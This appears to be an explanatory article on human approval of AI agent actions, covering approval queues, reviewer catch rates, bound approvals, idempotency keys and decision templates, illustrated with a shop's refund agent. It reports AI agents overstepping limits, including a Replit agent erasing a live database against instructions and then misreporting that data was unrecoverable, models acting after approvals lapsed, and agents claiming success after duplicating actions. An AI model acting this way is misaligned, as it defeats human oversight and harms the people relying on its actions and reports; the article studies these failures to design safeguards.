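# Human Approval of AI Recommendations: Staged Actions, Approval Queues and Reviewer Attention

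## What it means to approve an AI recommendation

Human approval of AI recommendations means that an AI system proposes an action and a person decides on it before anything happens. The system reads the case, chooses the action and fills in every detail, down to the sum of money or the exact text of a command. The result is a *staged action*, which is fully specified but cannot run until someone with authority releases it. Staged actions collect in an *approval queue*, where a *reviewer* approves, edits or rejects them.

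Most of these systems are AI agents, programs built around a language model that can operate other software, such as by sending an email, changing a file or paying a bill. Agents make mistakes, some of them expensive or impossible to undo, which is the usual reason for having a person approve their actions. People call this keeping a "human in the loop", although the phrase covers much more than approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses it for any setup in which people take an active part in a system's operation, even if they only label data or give feedback.

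An online shop might have an AI support agent that reads customers' complaints, looks up their orders and stages 200 refunds a day, each with a customer, an order, an amount and a reason. No money moves until a member of staff clicks "approve". Of these refunds, 198 are right and 2 are wrong, but nobody knows in advance which two. One might repeat a refund that the shop paid last week, and the other might return 480 dollars on an order that cost 48.

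### Approval, advice and monitoring

The shop could have bought a simpler system that only gives advice. The clerk would see a note that the customer qualifies for a refund, then open the payment software, type in the order number and the amount, and send the money. As with staging, nothing would happen unless the clerk acted. To issue the refund, though, the clerk would have to go back through the order, and might notice while typing that 480 dollars looks odd. Staging is attractive because it removes this work, but it also removes the incidental checking, so any checking that remains has to be deliberate.

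Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by the role they leave to the user. The roles range from operator, who does the planning and calls on the agent for help, through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. In their running example, an agent writes a research report. A consultant might describe what the report should look like. An approver confirms or refuses a choice the agent has already made, such as a casual, bullet-pointed format, and sees other formats only after refusing. The agent contacts the approver only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential, so the approver has much less to do than the shop's reviewer, who sees every refund.

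Monitoring after the fact gives the person even less power. The observer in the same scheme can only read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. The shop would have to find the 480-dollar payment in a log and ask the customer to send the money back. There are intermediate designs. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that developers build around language models, distinguishes approval before execution from review afterwards, in which the agent acts and a person inspects the results before the agent commits them or continues. It also describes escalation triggers, which let the agent run alone until a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence, brings in a person.

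Reviewing an action afterwards is sensible when it is easy to undo, such as a change to a file whose earlier version is saved. Payments, deletions and messages to customers are harder to undo, so the delay that prior approval causes is easier to justify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching the kind of oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, on the premise that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It places approval checkpoints alongside monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight, and would let developers relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable.

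### What a reviewer's record shows

Four rates describe what happens in the refund queue. The *base rate* is the share of recommendations in the queue that are bad, here 2 in 200, or 1%. The *approval rate* is the share of all staged actions that the reviewer approves. The *catch rate* is the share of bad recommendations that the reviewer rejects or corrects, so changing 480 dollars to 48 counts as a catch. The *false rejection rate* is the share of good recommendations that the reviewer rejects.

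If the reviewer approves all 200 decisions without reading them, 198 (99%) are right, but the catch rate is zero. Both wrong refunds go out, as they would have if the agent had paid customers directly, so the shop has paid the reviewer's salary for nothing. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that, among agents that can earn money on their own, one that needs only a simple approval carries much the same risk as one that needs none.

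Other reviewers of the same 200 refunds might do the following:

| What the reviewer does | Approval rate | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves all 200 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Rejects two good refunds and misses both bad ones | 99% | 0% | 1% | 98% |
| Rejects one bad refund and four good ones | 97.5% | 50% | 2% | 97.5% |
| Rejects only the two bad refunds | 99% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

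The reviewer who catches half the errors has the lowest share of correct decisions. On this measure, rejecting a good refund cancels out catching a bad one, so a reviewer beats blanket approval only by rejecting more bad refunds than good ones, and there are 99 good refunds for every bad one. But if a wrong payout costs the shop more than four times as much as a wrongly refused refund, the shop should prefer this reviewer, who stopped one bad refund and wrongly rejected four good ones.

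The approval rate is hardly a better guide. Write *b* for the base rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false rejection rate. Then, if the reviewer rejects bad refunds and never edits them:

approval rate = (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) + *b*(1 − *c*)

With *b* at 0.01, the last term cannot exceed 0.01. Going from catching no bad refunds to catching all of them therefore changes the approval rate by only one percentage point, and a slight change in how many good refunds the reviewer rejects would hide that. The shop can count approvals from its own log, but the log also records missed bad refunds as approvals. To calculate the catch rate, the shop needs an independent way to know which recommendations were bad.

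Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports both an approval rate and a catch rate for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users approve 97% of its permission prompts, which Anthropic says suggests that many of them approve by reflex. The approval rate alone can't establish that, since a flawless reviewer would approve 99% of refunds if only 1% should be refused. A controlled experiment provides better evidence. Each of 1,053 paid testers was shown one plainly dangerous command among ordinary prompts, and only 143 refused it, a catch rate of 13.6%. The testers may have been careless because they worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing such prompts. Even so, the catch rate would need a very large correction to be reassuring.

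Psychologists have names for several ways a reviewer can fail to check a recommendation properly. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking it oneself. *Vigilance decrement* is the decline in people's detection of rare signals the longer they monitor for them. *Habituation* is a weakening response to a stimulus repeated in the same form. People who build agents tend to speak more loosely of "approval fatigue", which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they are approving. That term obscures a practical difference, because automation bias can affect a reviewer's first decision of the day, while vigilance decrement and habituation take time or repetition to develop.

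### Older forms of the arrangement

Banks required a second person's consent long before AI agents existed. Under the "maker-checker" principle, one employee creates a transaction and another authorises it, to guard against both fraud and mistakes. In *Wire Transfer Internal Controls* (2017), the NCUA, the US regulator of credit unions (member-owned lenders), tells examiners to look for this separation. Credit unions with many employees have different people initiate, approve and reconcile wire transfers, while those with few staff may have a board member approve them. The guidance also calls for limits on transfer amounts, so that the approver is never the only safeguard.

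The closest parallel in computing is Terraform, a HashiCorp tool that sets up servers and networks from a written configuration. An engineer can have Terraform work out a plan of changes, save the plan to a file, inspect it and then apply it. As in an AI queue, a program proposes the changes. According to a HashiCorp tutorial, applying the saved file ensures that Terraform makes only the changes the engineer expects, even if the steps run on different machines at different times. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that Terraform asks for no further confirmation at that point, because it treats receiving the plan file as approval. A script can pass the file along without anyone having opened it, and Terraform will still treat the changes as approved.

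Hospitals and clinics stage orders for a doctor's signature. Connect Care's *Ordering*, a manual page for the clinical information system used across Alberta, describes "second sign" orders, which clerical staff in outpatient clinics enter for medication, laboratory tests and the like. Nobody else can see or carry out the order until a responsible prescriber signs it. The alternative is a "co-sign" order, which is visible at once and lets colleagues continue related work while it awaits the signature. In August 2026 Connect Care moved many surgical assistants' procedural orders from second sign to co-sign, provided that the assistant uses an order set that the physician has personalised and so, in effect, partly reviewed in advance.

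Prescribers can also save an order for later and then accept, edit or delete it. After 72 hours, the system discards inpatient orders marked ready for review. *ORDER PENDING*, a specification from the health-record software maker Epic, has fields for who held such an order back, when and why, and who released it.

In these older settings, people mostly set the pace because somebody had to type the transfer or the order, or change the configuration. An agent removes that limit. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that present users with actions and outputs faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Even at the shop's modest volume of 200 refunds a day, a reviewer working eight hours with no breaks or other tasks has 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each. Unlike an agent, a clerk who initiates a bad wire transfer also has to answer to an employer and could lose their job.

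### How common approval is now

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 widely used agent systems for coding, computer use and business as of April 2026. It found run-time approval in 15 of them (71%), including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor, Devin and Manus. The only more common safeguard, found in 16 systems, was letting people configure which files, tools or networks an agent may access.

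Wang and colleagues used official documentation, engineering blogs, system cards and public incident reports to identify 15 products that offer approval, but this count doesn't measure how often people use the feature. Many of these products don't offer the full choice to approve, edit or reject. The most common design lets the user allow or deny an action and have the software remember the answer, while LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the user edit an action before approving it. In coding tools, the person who answers the prompt is usually the person who set the task and wants it finished, whereas the shop's reviewer is checking refunds for other people.

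*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of practitioners, also suggests that people stay closely involved. It found that 68% of deployed agents ran fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% ran fewer than five. An intervention could be an answer to a question or a repair as well as an approval, so these figures give only a rough idea of how often people give approval.

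Both the defaults and the evidence have changed since April 2026. Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before running commands or modifying files. From 14 August, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans instead sent each action to an automated check by default, and in October the company announced the same default for most Claude apps. Ordinary approval prompts return if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Wang and colleagues had interpreted their count as a sign that human participation was more reliable than any automated alternative then available. Anthropic's experiment suggests otherwise, at least for people clicking through command prompts. The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes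 changes to production infrastructure.

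## From proposal to execution: how a staged action works

Suppose the shop's agent decides to refund 480 dollars on the order that cost 48. Before any money moves, the refund passes through several states, and the shop's software keeps a record at each one. Products name the states differently, but a complete sequence looks something like this:

| State | What the shop stores | Who or what can change the state |
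|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent's request: customer, order, amount, reason | Validation software |
| Validated | The request and the results of automatic checks | Queue software |
| Pending | A frozen copy of the request and its evidence, with a deadline | The reviewer, or the deadline |
| Approved | The decision, the reviewer's identity, the time and the exact refund | The payment component, or a second deadline |
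| Edited | The original refund, the change and the corrected refund | The payment component, or a second deadline |
| Rejected | The decision and the reason | Nobody; the agent must propose a new refund |
| Expired | The time at which the request or the approval lapsed | Nobody; the agent must propose a new refund |
| Executed | The payment provider's reference and the amount paid | Staff who can reverse payments |
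| Failed | The error, and whether the outcome is certain | The payment component, which may retry |
| Reversed | A second transaction linked to the first | Nobody |

The reviewer controls only the move out of the pending state. Software handles every other step, and it can pay the wrong refund even when the reviewer has decided carefully.

### Before the reviewer decides

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on programming with agents, separates four questions about a request: whether the software can interpret the fields, whether the named objects exist, whether this agent may ask for this effect, and whether a person has accepted exactly this effect. Validation answers the first three. The 480-dollar refund passes if the amount is a number, the order exists and the agent may issue refunds. A rule that no refund may exceed the price paid would stop it at this stage, before it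 took any of the reviewer's time.

Once the refund is pending, the software needs to save the exact request, because a language model asked to write it again might write something different. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for connecting agents to business software, saves the tool's name, its parameters, the records they refer to and a risk assessment. After approval, the software resumes from the saved copy. The agent can do other work in the meantime, but it has to treat the refund as undecided and shouldn't email the customer that the money is on its way.

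The shop should also keep an *evidence snapshot*, an unchangeable copy of what the reviewer saw when deciding. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends saving the full context before notifying the reviewer. A screen rebuilt from the shop's live database a month later might show an order history that the reviewer never saw.

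### When nobody replies

If the reviewer, Alice, is off sick, the refund needs another way out of the queue. Agent software often provides none. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) examined harnesses, the programs that run a model's tools and ask people for permission. Four of the five harnesses tested on this point wait indefinitely for an answer.

AWS advises setting a time limit, after which the software can notify a second reviewer, escalate to management or fall back on a safe default, typically blocking the action. *Right to History* (2026), a design for controlling and recording agents' actions, treats a time-out as a rejection. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) leaves the default to the organisation's policy. The UT Austin lecture rules out treating an operator's unavailability as permission.

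Blocking suits refunds because a day's delay does the shop little harm, though it may matter more to the customer. It is a worse default when the delay itself causes the damage, as with a staged request to freeze a stolen payment card. For such actions, the organisation needs a second reviewer on call or a narrow rule it has approved in advance.

An approval also needs its own deadline, since the facts behind it can change before the software acts. In the UT Austin example, an approval lapses after 15 minutes and works only once. Cancelling a task should also withdraw any of its requests still in the queue. In Joshi's catalogue, a stop command does this so that a late approval can't restart the task.

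### Why "Alice approved" is not enough

Suppose Alice does reply, and the shop's log records "Alice approved". That entry doesn't show the amount she saw or the rules that applied, and it doesn't control the payment. If the agent holds the shop's payment credential, the secret that the payment provider accepts as proof of authority, it can send money whether or not the entry exists.

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to a change in who holds the credential. Before agents, the person who approved a code change typically merged it from their own logged-in session, so the approver also held the power to merge. Now an agent can hold that power while a person reviews the change somewhere else.

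The UT Austin lecture illustrates this with an incident from July 2025. SaaStr, a business community for software founders, had repeatedly told an agent on the coding platform Replit not to change its code. The agent ran a destructive command on the live database anyway, erasing records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It was able to do so because the instruction was given only in conversation, while its credential still gave it access to the live database. Nobody had seen the exact command before it ran. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored.

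A *bound approval* is valid only for the exact action and arguments that the reviewer saw. Software usually enforces this with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from data that changes if any part of the data changes. *A Governed Agent Architecture for Natural-Language Dashboard Generation over Enterprise DataBrain* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a working version for an agent that queries a company's database. The software hashes the tool's name and arguments, so if the agent alters a query or a date range after approval, the hash no longer matches and the software requires a new approval. Each approval works only once, even if the call fails. The software also ignores any field in which the model could write its own confirmation.

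Wu and colleagues injected ten faults, including changed arguments, and the software responded as specified each time. These scripted tests by the system's own developers are a reasonable check that the mechanism works, but they don't show that it would withstand an attack.

Widely used products often bind approvals more loosely. Wang and colleagues found that LangChain and ChatGPT Actions tie approvals to the general tool rather than the exact command, while Devin, a coding agent, asks people to approve a plan or checkpoint. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for flaws, since fixed, that let three agent products act outside an approval. In five, the approval stayed valid after a relevant change, such as an edit to an approved script. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval didn't cover,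 for example because the approval screen had left out some of the arguments. The collection can't show how often such failures happen, but it suggests that rechecking for changes would miss many of them.

Binding does not protect against stale facts. Suppose Alice corrects the refund to 48 dollars at 10:14, unaware that a colleague refunded the same order by phone at 10:10. The corrected refund still matches its hash, but paying it would refund the order twice. In the UT Austin lecture, the software therefore rechecks the action's preconditions just before execution. In this case, it would check that the order has not already been refunded. If a precondition fails, the software stops and prepares a new request. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, treats approval as new information, and the software then evaluates the action again. *Right to History* reruns every check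 on an approved action because permissions may have changed during the wait.

Even capable agents can miss such changes. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which an approval, or a fact it relied on, lapsed partway through. The instructions permitted a change only while both still held. With no signal that anything had changed, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30 of 36. With a timely notice, these figures fell to one and zero, though the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B still went ahead in 15 runs. Notices are worth sending to good models, but they can arrive too late or not at all. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service making the change check the authority and apply the change in one indivisible step, so that approval cannot be withdrawn between the two.

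### Paying exactly once

Suppose there was no phone refund, and the payment component asks the provider to send the corrected 48 dollars, but the connection times out. The provider may never have received the request, may still be processing it, or may have sent the money without its reply getting through. If the shop tries again, it risks paying twice, and if it gives up, the customer may get nothing.

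*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) examines duplicated actions in 25,930 simulated episodes with nine models. When the action had taken effect and only the reply was lost, the strongest models, told to act exactly once, duplicated it in just 0.5% of episodes because they checked for its effect before retrying. When the original request was still in progress, that check revealed nothing, and the same models duplicated the action in 56% of episodes. When the network delivered one request twice, the figure was 74%.

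Li proves that better reasoning can't remove the second kind of failure. Suppose an agent relies on checking and always completes the task within a time *T* if the original request is lost. To do so, it must send a second request before *T*. Now suppose the original request isn't lost but takes effect after a delay longer than *T* + λ, where λ is the time a payment takes to appear in the records. Until the agent resends, every check gives the same result as if the request had been lost, so the agent resends and the action happens twice. Waiting longer helps only if somebody can put a limit on the delay.

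The remedy is an idempotency key, a label sent with every attempt at the same action. The provider acts on each key at most once and answers repeats with the original result. When Li let every write operation accept a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off their first attempt or changed it when they retried.

How the software makes the key therefore matters. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it by hashing the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a block of time. If the software recalculated that key in a later block, a retry would look like a new payment. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive the key from the record of the decision, so each approval corresponds to one payment, no matter how late the retry is. Without a dependable key, stopping is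 safer than retrying. Wu and colleagues' software, for example, never automatically repeats a database query, because the first attempt may have run.

The agent's own account of what happened is unreliable. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action. The shop should instead store a receipt with the provider's reference and the amount that moved. It will need this receipt for any reversal, which is a new transaction and needs separate authorization. Li counts a duplicate even if the agent later undoes it, since the customer was still charged twice.

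### The guarded-commit design

Bindschaedler and colleagues combine many of these protections in a design that they call a guarded commit, a commit being the moment when an action takes effect. They intend it for actions that the system can't cleanly undo. For the refund, it would work as follows:

1. A transaction manager gives the refund an identifier. It fixes the version of the shop's approval policy and notes how far the *ledger* extends. The ledger is append-only, meaning that software can add records but can't alter or delete earlier ones.
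2. A validator examines the plan, a map of the possible steps from reading the complaint to paying the customer, and works out which approvals each route requires.
3. Alice sees an evidence snapshot and approves, edits or rejects the refund. The software adds her decision to the ledger with the snapshot, her identity and credentials, the policy version and the times.
4. An adapter, the only component that holds the payment credential, checks the record and either pays or refuses.

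The adapter pays only if four conditions hold:

1. **Coverage.** The steps actually taken form a route in the validated plan, and that route includes the required kind of approval. If refunds above 100 dollars need a manager, a clerk's approval on the route for small refunds won't release 480 dollars. The workflow software records the route; the language model never supplies it.
2. **Pinning.** The decision belongs to the same policy version and the same state of the ledger that the manager fixed at the start.
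3. **Identity.** The refund about to go out has the same hash as the refund in the decision record.
4. **Valid reuse or automation.** If an earlier decision or an automatic rule replaces a fresh human decision, it has passed its own tests.

The record of an edit contains three hashes. When Alice changes 480 dollars to 48, they are *H*<sub>pre</sub> for the agent's refund, *H*<sub>Δ</sub> for her change, and *H*<sub>post</sub> for the corrected refund. Before adding the record, the software checks that applying the change to the original produces the corrected version. The adapter then pays only a refund that matches *H*<sub>post</sub>. That hash alone would be enough to stop anyone altering the 48 dollars. The other two record that the agent had asked for 480, which the shop needs if it wants to count Alice's correction as a catch.

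The ledger and the payment provider's records can still differ. If the payment fails after the decision is in the ledger, the adapter retries with the same idempotency key. If a payment goes through without a ledger entry, the workflow blocks further actions on the same order or requests a new review.

All of this depends on keeping the credential away from the agent. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run terminal commands in an environment where the agent can access the user's credentials, so it could bypass the adapter. An organisation could issue a short-lived token that works for one transaction, or route every payment through a proxy that checks for a valid decision. An agent under an attacker's control could then prevent refunds, but couldn't forge an approval. The guarantee fails if the attacker controls the manager, validator,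 adapter or ledger service.

The design also has a gap that matters for refunds, because none of the four conditions requires rechecking facts outside the system. The colleague's refund by phone wouldn't change the hashes, the route or the pinned policy, so the adapter would pay again. Pinning lets an auditor reconstruct the decision under the rules that applied when Alice made it, but to avoid paying twice, the shop would have to add the check for earlier refunds.

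### Reusing an earlier decision

A reviewer who has already decided a case shouldn't have to decide it again. Under the guarded-commit design, software may reuse a decision only if the policy version is the same, the new case exactly matches the old one after normalisation (which removes differences such as line endings), and the original reviewer's authority is sufficient and still valid. The software then writes a new record that points back to the original decision. It can't base one reused decision on another.

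For a code change, two cases match only if the repository, policy, test results and normalised change are all the same. Choosing what to compare is harder for refunds. Two requests with the same customer, order and amount match exactly, but the second is probably a duplicate that Alice should reject. If the comparison included the order's refund history, the requests would no longer match once the first refund was paid, and the second request would go to her.

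Bindschaedler and colleagues tested reuse by replaying 271,035 public records of people's decisions about AI agents' code, machine translations for Wikipedia and a writing assistant's suggestions. They counted how many reviews the software could have skipped and how often its decision would have differed from the person's. They also tried adding automatic rules, one for code changes that touch only documentation and one for short, low-risk translations.

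| Workload | Records | Reviews skipped, reuse only | Disagreement, reuse only | Reviews skipped, reuse and rules | Disagreement, reuse and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 33,056 | 0.9% | 0.04% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 27.6% | 72.0% | 27.6% |

The disagreement columns count all cases, including those that a person still reviewed, which makes reuse look better than it is. Among skipped reviews alone, using rules where they existed, the software's decision differed from the person's about 1% of the time for code, 42% for translations and 38% for writing suggestions. The translation rule did especially badly, with a different decision from the person's in roughly 63% of the reviews it removed. It checked length, structure and glossary terms, but people also smoothed awkward phrasing and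 moved words around. For writing suggestions, the software compared the preceding text, the prompt template and the policy version, but not the suggestion itself, so two different suggestions at the same point could count as the same case. That probably explains some of the disagreement, although people also change their minds.

A disagreement isn't necessarily an error, since the person may have been wrong or just preferred another wording. Even so, these results support reuse for code changes, where it saves little work, but are evidence against it in the two settings where it would save the most.

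In two further tests, replay reproduced the stored hash in all 252,386 records that contained the reviewed item (7.9% of the translations did not), and the validator judged 999 synthetic plans correctly. It accepted the sound plans and rejected those with an approval that was missing, of the wrong kind or absent from some routes. Bindschaedler and colleagues wrote these plans themselves and describe the exercise as a unit test. The public records contained no proof of the reviewers' authority, so the reuse figures show how often cases recur, not how often the full rules would permit reuse. The evaluation did not compare the design with an approval system in actual use. It shows that the design is feasible, but not whether it would prevent more bad actions than existing tools.

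### Approving limits instead of single actions

A reviewer can also approve a bounded set of future actions. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a chemistry laboratory where an agent chose which samples to run through an instrument that separates and identifies chemicals. Before the agent could start, a researcher received a card showing the objective, the samples the agent might use, the measurement method and the maximum number of injections into the instrument. If the researcher refused, the plan remained a draft. After approval, software checked each injection against these limits, and nobody had to approve each one individually. The researcher could turn the agent's execution on or off with a separate switch.

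The campaign used 20 injections. During the longest stretch without a message from the researcher, almost eight and a half hours, the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. Software rejected or deferred 12 of 465 tool calls. One came before the researcher had switched execution on, and six were repeated calls or samples already in the queue. The rest involved a campaign that already existed, an instrument in use or a full queue. The agent never tried an unapproved method or exceeded the injection limit, so the campaign hardly tested these two limits, which mattered most. Nobody used the emergency stop, which would have blocked new submissions but let a running injection finish.

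The approval was easier to bypass than the checks. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface offered no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went straight into the campaign record. The researcher was entitled to make the change, but the software was now enforcing a limit that had never appeared on an approval card. A bound approval would cover all the limits together, and changing any of them would cancel it and produce a new card.

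The shop could approve refunds of up to 20 dollars, one per order, until Friday, with a limit of 500 dollars in total. Without the limit on the total, an agent could issue hundreds of 19-dollar refunds and stay within its authority. AWS would tie each standing permission to a specific command, pattern of parameters or resource, and keep it revocable. It would also require regular reconfirmation for riskier actions or exclude them entirely. The reviewer exercises judgement when granting the permission and never sees the individual refunds, so a 15-dollar refund to the wrong customer would go through.

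### A valid approval can still be a bad decision

Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their contract doesn't establish whether the reviewer decided correctly. If Alice approves the original 480-dollar refund without reading it, her approval can meet all four conditions, and the customer would receive 480 dollars for a 48-dollar order. The evidence snapshot will prove that the order's price was on her screen, but not that she looked at it. Similarly, the laboratory's checks control which requests reach the instrument but don't assess whether an experiment is hazardous. Staging can guarantee that somebody with authority made a decision and that the software carried out exactly that decision, only once.

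## The fixed decision template: fields, order and response options

What the approval screen shows Alice affects whether she notices that 480 dollars is ten times the price of the order. A *decision template* is the fixed set of fields and response options that the software uses to present every staged action. As on a paper form, the labels stay in the same places and only the entries change.

Without a template, a reviewer might have to scroll through the agent's conversation with the customer to work out what it proposes to do. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) rejects chat transcripts for reviewing agents that manage computer networks. Its design gives the reviewer a structured bundle that the organisation can score, archive and replay.

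### A template for one refund

For the 480-dollar refund, the shop's template might look like this:

| Field | Entry for this refund | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Refund 480.00 dollars to the card used for the order | The approval covers exactly this, so no detail can be missing |
| Target | Order 7731, one kettle, 48.00 dollars paid | The right amount can still go to the wrong order |
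| Consequence | The money leaves at once and the customer gets an email | An action can have effects that its name doesn't mention |
| How to undo it | Only by asking the customer to send the money back | An irreversible mistake justifies a slower decision |
| Checks | Order exists: passed. No earlier refund: passed. Refund no higher than price paid: not run | The reviewer needn't repeat the first two, and can see that the third is missing |
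| Evidence | Customer's message (link). Order record (link). Photo of damage: none supplied | The reviewer can compare the agent's account with its sources |
| Reason | The kettle arrived broken | The reviewer can apply the shop's refund policy |
| Uncertainty | Nothing but the customer's message confirms the damage | The reviewer knows where to look first |
| Deadline | 17:00 today, after which the request expires unpaid | The reviewer knows how long there is to investigate, and what happens if nobody answers |

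The shop's software should fill in most of these entries from its own records and leave the agent to write only the reason and the uncertainty. If the agent also wrote the target line after misreading the price, it could enter 480 dollars there too, and the two figures would match. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises against counting an explanation as evidence unless it makes a check possible. By that standard, a link to the customer's message is evidence, unlike the statement "the customer qualifies for a refund".

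The same guide also recommends that each request name the decision's owner, the work on hold, the event that will restart it and the reason automation can't decide. That reason is most useful when only some actions go to a person. If Alice knows that the refund reached her because the customer sent no photo, she can start with the missing photo.

The order of the fields can also help. In this template the price is directly below the refund, so Alice can compare them without searching. The agent's reason comes late because a believable story about a broken kettle might make her less likely to question the amount. This order is a plausible guess that hasn't been tested.

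A fixed set of fields also exposes gaps. If the agent left the price check out of a free-form summary, Alice would have to remember that there should be one. In the template, she can see that it was "not run". This works only if the software doesn't leave fields blank. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends distinguishing between values that are missing, illegible, ambiguous and inapplicable, and showing a missing confidence score as unavailable, never as zero.

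### Templates for network changes and financial documents

Bilal and colleagues write their review bundle as

*R* = (Δ, Pre, Checks, Canary, Rollback, Ptrs(*E*))

Suppose a web service slows down after a new release, and an agent proposes switching off one of the new features. The bundle would contain:

- Δ, the exact change to the settings;
- Pre, the conditions that must hold beforehand, such as the service being able to run without the feature;
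- Checks, the required tests, including tests against the organisation's policies;
- Canary, a plan for trying the change on a small part of the system first;
- Rollback, the signs that should trigger a reversal and the steps for carrying it out;
- Ptrs(*E*), pointers into *E*, the record of every query the agent ran and the result it got.

A shop could run a canary, or small trial, on a batch of 200 refunds by paying five and waiting for complaints, but it can't do this with a single refund. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) has a similar list for changes to running services, but adds explicit conditions for judging afterwards whether the change succeeded. These conditions are useful because a reply confirming that the software accepted a change doesn't show that the service recovered.

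Reviewers can easily put too much trust in the checks field. Bilal and colleagues note that even a sound automatic check covers only the rules and properties someone has modelled, and can't make up for stale evidence. Tests may also pass without running the lines the agent changed. "All tests passed" is therefore a poor entry unless the reviewer can also see what the tests covered.

Lonkar's proposal addresses the different problem of whether software has read a document correctly. In its example, a bank statement shows a payroll payment as "(480,000.00)", where the parentheses mean that money left the account. If the software recorded this as a positive amount, the reviewer's evidence packet would include an image of the original entry, its position on the page, the exact characters, the converted value, the column, the confidence score and the result of a balance check. The balance was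 2,610,250 before the payment and the next printed balance is 2,130,250, which fits a payment of 480,000 but not a receipt. With the image beside the converted value, the reviewer can see that the software read the digits correctly but got the sign wrong.

A refund template needs elements of both designs. The network bundle mainly covers what the change will do and how to reverse it, and has no separate field for uncertainty or a deadline. Lonkar's packet helps establish whether the facts are right. Neither proposal includes evidence that it improves reviewers' decisions. Lonkar states that the packet is a design specification, not the result of a user study, and Bilal and colleagues caution that their bundle doesn't guarantee good approvals.

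### What the reviewer can answer

The simplest template has two buttons, approve and deny. If Alice spots a wrong amount, she has to deny the refund, and the customer waits while the agent prepares another. The delay makes it tempting to approve an action that is nearly right. With an edit button, she can change 480 to 48 immediately. But she can mistype too, so the software should rerun its checks on the edited refund.

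Sometimes Alice won't know the answer. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, in which agents propose and test changes to the company's recommendation software. Reviewers can approve, revise, defer or reject a proposal. They see only proposals that have passed validation, and ideas that still need evidence stay on a separate list, so reviewers don't have to use deferral to return unfinished work. Lonkar similarly lets the reviewer abstain or escalate. When Alice defers a refund, the system should record what she is waiting for and keep a deadline, or the queue will slowly fill with cases nobody wants to decide.

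Approving with comments is riskier than it looks because the payment software doesn't act on the comment. If Alice clicks "approve" and types "but only the 48 dollars they paid", the software will still send the 480 dollars she approved. She has to enter any change to the action as an edit. Comments are better for explaining her decision to an auditor or another reviewer.

Akhtar and Freeman (2026), in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, propose a way for reviewers' comments to affect the decision. They point out that a one-click approval records that a person agreed but not what that person checked. In their design for labelling data from heating and cooling equipment, several agents argue for and against each possible label, and every argument has a source and a score. The reviewer can accept, reject, modify or add arguments. The software recalculates the scores after every change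 and finally selects the label with the highest total. In an invented warranty case, the reviewer's changes shift the leading diagnosis from a sensor fault to a linkage fault.

This leaves a much better record but takes more effort, and Akhtar and Freeman would reserve the full procedure for uncertain cases. It also makes the reviewer's authority indirect, since a reviewer who disagrees with the result has to alter the arguments until the total changes. The totals depend on rather arbitrary numbers. Akhtar and Freeman chose the initial scores in the warranty case for illustration, and any argument a reviewer adds starts at 0.85 out of 1.

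A reviewer who clicks "always allow" is deciding about future actions as well as the current one. Wang and colleagues describe how these clicks gradually widen what an agent may do, with no principled way to narrow it again. If Alice clicked "always allow" on a 15-dollar refund, she might mean refunds to this customer, any refund of up to 15 dollars, or all refunds. A safer design would have her approve explicit limits on a separate template, much as the chemistry laboratory's researcher did, and would list her existing permissions so that she could withdraw them.

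### When one answer takes more work

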